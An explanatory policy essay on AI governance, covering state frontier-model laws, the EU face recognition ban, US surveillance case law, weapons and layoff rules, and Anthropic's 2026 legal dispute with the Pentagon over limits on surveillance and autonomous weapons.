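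Barak worries about dangerous models, but he also worries that if governments limit the best AI to a few trusted companies and agencies, those organizations may gain too much power over everyone else. He therefore prefers narrow rules aimed at specific, measurable risks to broad restrictions based on hypothetical ones. This preference also suits OpenAI, which sells access to its models as widely as it can. He would still regulate surveillance now, because existing laws don't account for how AI can identify and monitor people.

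Narrow rules fit measurable harms better than others. An auditor can count police searches and false matches, but can't easily count the people who stayed home from a protest because of cameras. By the time a harm can be measured, the practice causing it may be hard to change, which is the Collingridge dilemma again.

Barak doubts that pausing AI development would automatically give society time to adapt. Governments reacted to Covid-19 within weeks but have taken decades over climate change. Harm from surveillance and job loss may be more like climate change, because it builds up gradually and people disagree about the cause. If so, slowing AI would do little good unless governments used the extra time, and they would have more reason to start now on the laws that take longest.

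### Whether talk of future danger distracts from present harm

Critics often say that warnings about future AI draw attention away from the people AI is hurting now. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 *Nature* editorial that told readers to "[s]top talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Brauner and Chan (2023), who had helped organize a public statement on the risk of extinction from AI, replied in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* that present and future harms share causes, such as companies' incentives to release systems without enough safety checks. They argued that independent audits could find bias in face recognition today and more dangerous failures later.

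Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the charge of distraction in three online experiments between February and June 2024. The 10,800 participants were mostly Americans but included 1,500 people in Britain. Some read five news items about AI as a threat to humanity's survival. Others read about immediate harms such as bias, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing different outcomes. In the later experiments they also rated how likely those outcomes were and how much they would matter.

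Reading about extinction made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but it did not consistently make them less concerned about immediate harms. In the third experiment, all groups thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

One result gives the charge some support. In the second experiment, the items about extinction lowered people's ratings of how much immediate harms would matter by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. After a correction for the number of tests, the p-value was 0.051, just above the usual cutoff of 0.05. In the third experiment, which was larger, the difference was 0.11 points in the opposite direction and could easily be chance. The drop in the second experiment was therefore probably chance too, though the experiments can't rule out a small effect.

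A person who reads five headlines can worry about two problems at once, but legislatures have limited time and research funders limited money. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people see AI, notes that the experiments leave open whether talk of extinction affects funding or regulators' attention. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says only that such talk doesn't *automatically* come at the expense of present problems.

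Anthropic's draft bill looks like an example of what the critics fear because it would let the government block a model over biological weapons but not over mass surveillance. But nobody has shown that Congress would pass a surveillance law if it ignored biological weapons. The two kinds of law would probably also need different experts and go through different committees.

Talking about present harm may be a better way to win support for rules about future AI than warning about extinction. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that extinction warnings have not led to sustained public action. They tested messages on 1,063 people and found support for talking about closer harms, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health. People who mainly fear extinction therefore have a practical reason to talk about unemployment, but voters who support a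 law to protect jobs may not support a limit on training models.

### Measures that do and don't depend on growth

Some measures are worth having whether harm grows, shrinks or stays the same. Police should be required to have other evidence before they arrest someone flagged by face recognition software. If the software improves, this rule will rarely get in their way, and if they search more often, it will prevent more wrongful arrests. Allowing enough time to check each military target is also useful whether the software is good or bad, at least when the target isn't about to move.

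Better records are useful under every view because they would help show which is right, so Andreessen should want them as much as Carlini does. Governments could publish how many face searches police run and how many lead to wrongful arrests. Armies could disclose which strikes used AI and how many civilians they killed. Statistical agencies could ask firms which tasks they give to AI. Some military records would have to stay secret, but an independent inspector could still see them.

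Governments also need people who can test AI, because rules that rely on tests can't work without them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticizes a plan from OpenAI because most of what it requires doesn't exist yet, including measurement methods and organizations to do assessments. Anthropic admits that its own plan has a similar gap. Training testers takes years and costs little compared with a mistaken ban, so it makes sense to start even before a government decides whether to block anything.

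Other measures make sense only if harm is likely to grow. A permanent basic income large enough to replace wages would be a very expensive response to unemployment of 4 percent. Slowing AI development would delay new medicines along with new weapons. People who expect harm to follow adoption, or to fall as systems improve, have good reason to reject both for now.

The case for banning fully autonomous weapons in domestic policing also depends mostly on future harm, but a ban would do very little harm today because police hardly rely on such weapons. If the ban did 0.1 units of harm and could prevent 10, a 1 percent chance of the larger harm would be enough for the ban's expected benefit to equal the harm it did. The ban would do more harm once police departments had bought the weapons and trained officers to use them.

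Governments can act now on job losses by passing laws whose cost depends on how much harm occurs. Wage insurance pays out more when more people have to take lower-paid jobs, so it would be fairly cheap if AI displaced few workers. Legislators could also agree in advance to expand income support when employment in occupations exposed to AI falls by a set amount. They would need to choose the employment measure carefully, because payroll figures leave out freelancers.

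## What present laws and contracts restrain

The trigger for a legal limit on AI can be a system's capability, its use or an outcome. California's law on frontier models, the most advanced ones, applies when a developer trains a model with enough computing power, a rough measure of capability. The European Union bans most live face recognition by police, however good the software is. American employers must give notice of mass layoffs, whether or not AI contributed to them.

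A law or contract that limits a use of AI should keep working as AI improves, unless better AI lets an agency get the same result in a way the rule doesn't cover. A limit on an outcome may stay effective even longer, but someone has to notice the outcome and prove who caused it.

### State laws on frontier models

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish how they manage catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 1, 2027, but allows only 72 hours for incident reports. Illinois's SB 315 will also require large developers to have annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (July 2026).

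These laws barely cover surveillance, job loss or war. California's law defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model helping with a biological or similar weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control. This definition doesn't cover the loss of a million jobs, or a government identifying the people behind a million anonymous accounts. It also excludes risks from the federal government's lawful activities, which include most of what the Pentagon would do with a model.

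Computing power also becomes a worse measure of capability over time. Suppose developers need a third as much each year to reach the same capability. A model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take about 4 × 10^24 in three years, and the law would no longer cover a company that trained nothing larger. That may not matter much for a law about catastrophes, if the newest models are the most dangerous. But a computing threshold would be a bad basis for a surveillance law, because training a model that can unmask pseudonymous accounts, as some models already can, will take less and less computing power.

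### Face recognition under the EU's AI Act

Since February 2, 2025, the EU's AI Act has barred police from using live face recognition in public places, except to find missing people and victims of crimes such as trafficking, to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life, or to find suspects in certain serious crimes. A judge or independent authority must approve each use, though in urgent cases police may start first and apply within 24 hours. A country must also pass its own law before its police can use the exceptions. The Act also bans companies and agencies from building face databases out of pictures scraped from the internet.

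The EU AI Act's ban on police use of live face recognition applies regardless of accuracy, so it will restrain police just as much when the technology is nearly perfect. But searches of recorded footage fall under weaker rules, which the Act originally scheduled to take effect on August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing those rules until as late as December 2027.

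In March 2025 Hungary's parliament banned events such as Budapest Pride and let police use face recognition to identify people who attended. Civil liberties groups said this broke the EU's AI Act, but the Act's ban on live face recognition may not apply if police only compare pictures afterward.

Newer software could widen the gap. A tool that searches video for people who change clothes several times a day doesn't recognize faces, so it probably falls outside the ban too. The Act also exempts systems that governments use only for national security, which are the ones people know least about.

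### Warrants and purchased data

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people from unreasonable searches. Courts traditionally held that it didn't protect records people had shared with a company, such as a bank. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court made an exception for location data, requiring police to get a warrant before obtaining seven days of a suspect's location records from a phone company.

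The Court extended this in *Chatrie v. United States* on June 29, 2026. Police had identified a bank robber with a geofence warrant, which requires a company to disclose which phones were in a certain area at a certain time. UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) explains that *Chatrie* involved a few hours of data, compared with days or months in *Carpenter*. The robber had opted in to Google's location history, but Justice Elena Kagan wrote for a 6–3 majority that people don't give up their privacy "just by doing the ordinary things cellphone users do", as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Police therefore need a warrant, but the law firm Paul, Weiss notes that the Court left open whether the one in this case was valid. A warrant that covers everybody near a bank may still be enough.

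Federal agencies can avoid the warrant requirement by buying the data. According to Just Security, they hold that *Carpenter* applies only when the government compels a company to hand over records. On that reading, a detective needs a warrant to get two hours of one suspect's movements from Google, but an agency can buy a year of a million people's movements from a data broker without one.

The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act would stop agencies from buying certain sensitive data that they would otherwise need a warrant to get. The House passed it in 2024 with support from both parties, but the Senate didn't take it up. A similar bill, the Government Surveillance Reform Act, is still pending. Under a 2024 policy, intelligence agencies are supposed to give extra protection to "sensitive" purchased data, but Just Security points out that the policy doesn't specify that location data is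 sensitive. Each agency decides that for itself, partly by judging whether a dataset contains a "substantial" volume of Americans' personal information.

*Carpenter* and *Chatrie* restrain how the government collects data. They put no clear limit on what an agency may infer from data it already has, and language models make those inferences easier. A ban on buying the data would help even as models improve, because a model can't analyze records the agency doesn't have. It would do less about data that agencies have already bought, unless they also had to delete it.

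### The June 2026 memorandum

President Biden's 2024 rules on AI for national security prohibited some uses outright. Agencies could not, for example, use AI to track people solely because they had exercised their constitutional rights, or remove humans from decisions about using nuclear weapons. According to Just Security, the rules left agencies too much discretion and relied almost entirely on them to supervise themselves.

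President Trump replaced these rules on June 5, 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directs agencies not to use AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities" or to censor free speech. The surveillance clause adds little to existing law. If agencies can lawfully buy Americans' location data, they can also lawfully use a model to analyze it. EPIC, a privacy group, says the memorandum only "pays lip service" to civil liberties and gives agencies little guidance on protecting them.

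The administration argues that the old rules slowed adoption while rival countries used AI with little regard for human oversight. The memorandum makes commanders and agency heads responsible for following privacy law. It also tells officials to write a new governance policy for national security AI within 90 days (by September 3). That policy should match the rules for civilian agencies as far as appropriate. Those rules require testing and human oversight for high-impact uses, so the new policy could restore some safeguards. It seems not to have been published by early December. The memorandum also calls for a classified annex, so the public may never see some of the rules.

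### Rules on weapons

The EU's AI Act exempts systems used only for military purposes. In the United States, the main policy on autonomous weapons is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised under the Biden administration in January 2023. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, though the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review when the military urgently needs a weapon. The directive doesn't ban autonomous weapons, and it leaves officials to decide how much human judgment is appropriate.

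Trump's memorandum also ordered an update of this directive by September 3. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) warned in June that the update could radically change how the United States approaches AI in war. The Pentagon doesn't appear to have published the update yet, so the 2023 text is the latest public version.

The directive's reviews apply to autonomous weapons but not to software like Maven that only proposes targets, even if an officer approves each one after only a glance. As the software improves, an army can therefore leave more of the decision to it while a person still formally approves every strike.

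The laws of war are broader because they cover attacks with any weapon. Commanders must distinguish civilians from fighters, and they may not attack when the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. These rules still apply as AI improves, but they are hard to enforce. Barakat, the Syrian laborer who lost his arm in an American strike, couldn't get the US military to accept his claim.

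Governments have discussed a treaty on autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, but no such treaty is in force. In 2023 they asked a group of experts to draft the elements of an agreement and report to a conference in 2026. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called for a binding treaty by the same year. The group works by consensus, so one government can block a text that nearly all the others support. In a 2024 General Assembly vote, 166 countries supported further talks and only Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against. Any treaty would bind only the countries that ratified it.

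### Layoff laws and union contracts

No US federal law limits how many workers an employer may replace with AI. Existing protections apply to layoffs whatever the cause. Under the WARN Act of 1988, a company with at least 100 full-time employees must usually give 60 days' notice before it closes a site or lays off many people there. Employers in the EU must consult workers' representatives before mass layoffs. Unemployment insurance replaces part of a worker's lost pay, for up to 26 weeks in most US states.

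Laws on layoff notice and unemployment insurance don't depend on what AI can do, but they are poorly suited to the job losses seen so far. Employers have mostly hired fewer young people instead of laying off staff. A graduate who can't find a job gets no layoff notice and usually no unemployment insurance, because eligibility depends on past work. Freelancers who lose projects to an AI agent generally get neither.

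Some governments have started to collect information. Since March 2025, New York State has asked employers that file a layoff notice whether automation was a reason. Hardly any seem to have said yes in the first year. AI may have caused few of those layoffs, but employers also have little reason to give an answer that will bring bad publicity.

Some union contracts are much stricter. The agreement between dockworkers and port employers on the US East and Gulf coasts, which runs until 2030, bars fully automated terminals however well they work. The ban has force because the ports still need dockworkers. Most office workers have no union that could win a similar term.

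Most measures aimed specifically at job displacement by AI are still proposals. Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced a bill in November 2025 that would make large employers report layoffs caused by AI. Amodei has proposed tax incentives and wage insurance. The United States has paid wage insurance to some older workers who lost their jobs to foreign trade, but that program has accepted no new groups of workers since 2022, and it didn't cover people replaced by software.

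### Anthropic's two restrictions

A company can set limits by contract that the law doesn't, as Anthropic did with the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California gives the most detailed account.

American defense and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Anthropic let them use it for work such as offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce these two limits on the Pentagon's systems, and it couldn't see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do, so it might never have found out if the Pentagon had broken the contract.

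In fall 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions on Claude and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on autonomous weapons and on mass surveillance of Americans. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, said Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that existing law wasn't written for what AI can do with Americans' data. He also offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

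Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei on February 24, 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but he gave the company three days to agree to supply Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, treating it as a danger to national security, and cut it off from military work. Alternatively, he might treat it as essential and use the Defense Production Act to force it to comply.

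Amodei refused on February 26. The next day, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that military contractors could no longer do any business with the company. The formal designation followed on March 3, and Anthropic challenged it in two courts.

### The arguments on each side

The government's best argument is that elected leaders, not a supplier, should decide how the military fights. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who led the negotiations, said Anthropic told him in December that the military would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. A commander in the middle of an operation can't wait for a company's permission. An Anthropic executive had also questioned a contractor about Claude's use in an operation abroad, and Michael wrote that this made him doubt whether the software would keep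 working when the military needed it. Media reports identified the operation as the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

Anthropic replied that it can't access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it. Amodei also told the Pentagon that he had no objection to how it had used Claude in the operation. The government later said the danger was that Anthropic could deliver a secretly altered new version, and conceded that real-time interference wasn't its main worry. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, noted that the Pentagon and its contractors can test each version before using it.

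The government's conduct also makes the danger look smaller. On March 4, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a contract. The National Security Agency began using Anthropic's Mythos model in April, according to news reports in the court record.

The Pentagon's chief technology officer said no extra restriction on surveillance was needed because law and Pentagon policy already bar mass surveillance of Americans. But the two sides mean different things by surveillance. Just Security reports that the Pentagon doesn't count its bulk purchases of data as surveillance, while Amodei has specifically warned about AI assembling purchased records into a picture of anyone's life.

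### Two rulings under two laws

Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on August 27. On September 25 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against the company two to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The courts were reviewing separate designations under different laws.

| | California court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A procurement law for national security systems (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
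| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage or otherwise "subvert" a system | Sabotage or otherwise "manipulate" a product |
| Is a bad motive necessary? | Yes | No |
| Why the government acted | To punish Anthropic's public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Result | Set the designation aside | Left the designation in place |

Much of the difference comes from the definitions. The D.C. Circuit accepted that Anthropic probably had "noble intentions", but held that the 2018 law applies to a company's conduct whatever its motives. In the majority's view, training Claude to refuse certain tasks is manipulation by Anthropic, and the military can't avoid this by keeping an old version forever. The judges said they had "no quarrel" with the California ruling, which applied a narrower law.

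The two courts disagree about why the government acted. Lin found that it retaliated against Anthropic for criticizing it, and she relied partly on how quickly officials produced a justification after Hegseth announced the result. The D.C. Circuit looked at a longer period. Its majority pointed out that Anthropic had argued for limits on AI for years without losing any military work, according to the extract in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). The Pentagon acted only when the negotiations failed. That timing suggests the refusal mattered most, but it doesn't explain why the Pentagon went beyond ending the contract and labeled the company a security risk.

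Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought the 2018 law covers deception and subversion, not a supplier that openly enforces its contract. She warned that under the majority's reading, whichever company replaces Anthropic will have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The label stays in place unless the court agrees to the request, which was still pending on November 20. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would agree, citing three major rulings in favor of the executive branch that it has overturned since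 2018. The government was expected to appeal the California ruling, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

### How much a contract can restrain

The Pentagon could get AI free of Anthropic's two limits without waiting for the courts. In May it announced deals with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle to put their AI on its classified networks for "lawful operational use". OpenAI has said its deal bans mass domestic surveillance, but the ban may not cover purchased data if the Pentagon's definition of such surveillance applies.

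A few refusals among human staff can stop an abuse, but a government that wants AI needs only one supplier to agree. Suppose each of nine companies independently had a 90 percent chance of insisting on a limit. The chance that all nine would insist is

0.9^9 ≈ 39%

so the government would have a 61 percent chance of finding at least one that didn't. Real companies watch one another, which could push the figure either way. They might all hold out together, or each might give in because it expects a rival to.

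A supplier also has more leverage when nobody else can match its product. Hegseth told Amodei that he had many other vendors, but agencies still wanted Mythos. Contractual limits on ordinary uses, such as sorting messages, will therefore probably weaken as more companies sell models that are good enough.

The June memorandum makes such limits harder to negotiate with any supplier. It tells agencies to ensure that no company can block their use of an AI system the military depends on, and to end contracts with companies whose conduct repeatedly conflicts with its policies. Read narrowly, the first instruction would cover only technical controls such as a remote off switch, but a broader reading might also cover contract clauses that forbid a use.

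Even if Anthropic wins completely in court, its two restrictions won't be restored, because Lin's ruling leaves the Pentagon free to end its contracts with Anthropic lawfully and choose another supplier. Only a law could apply the same limits to every supplier and to software the Pentagon builds itself.
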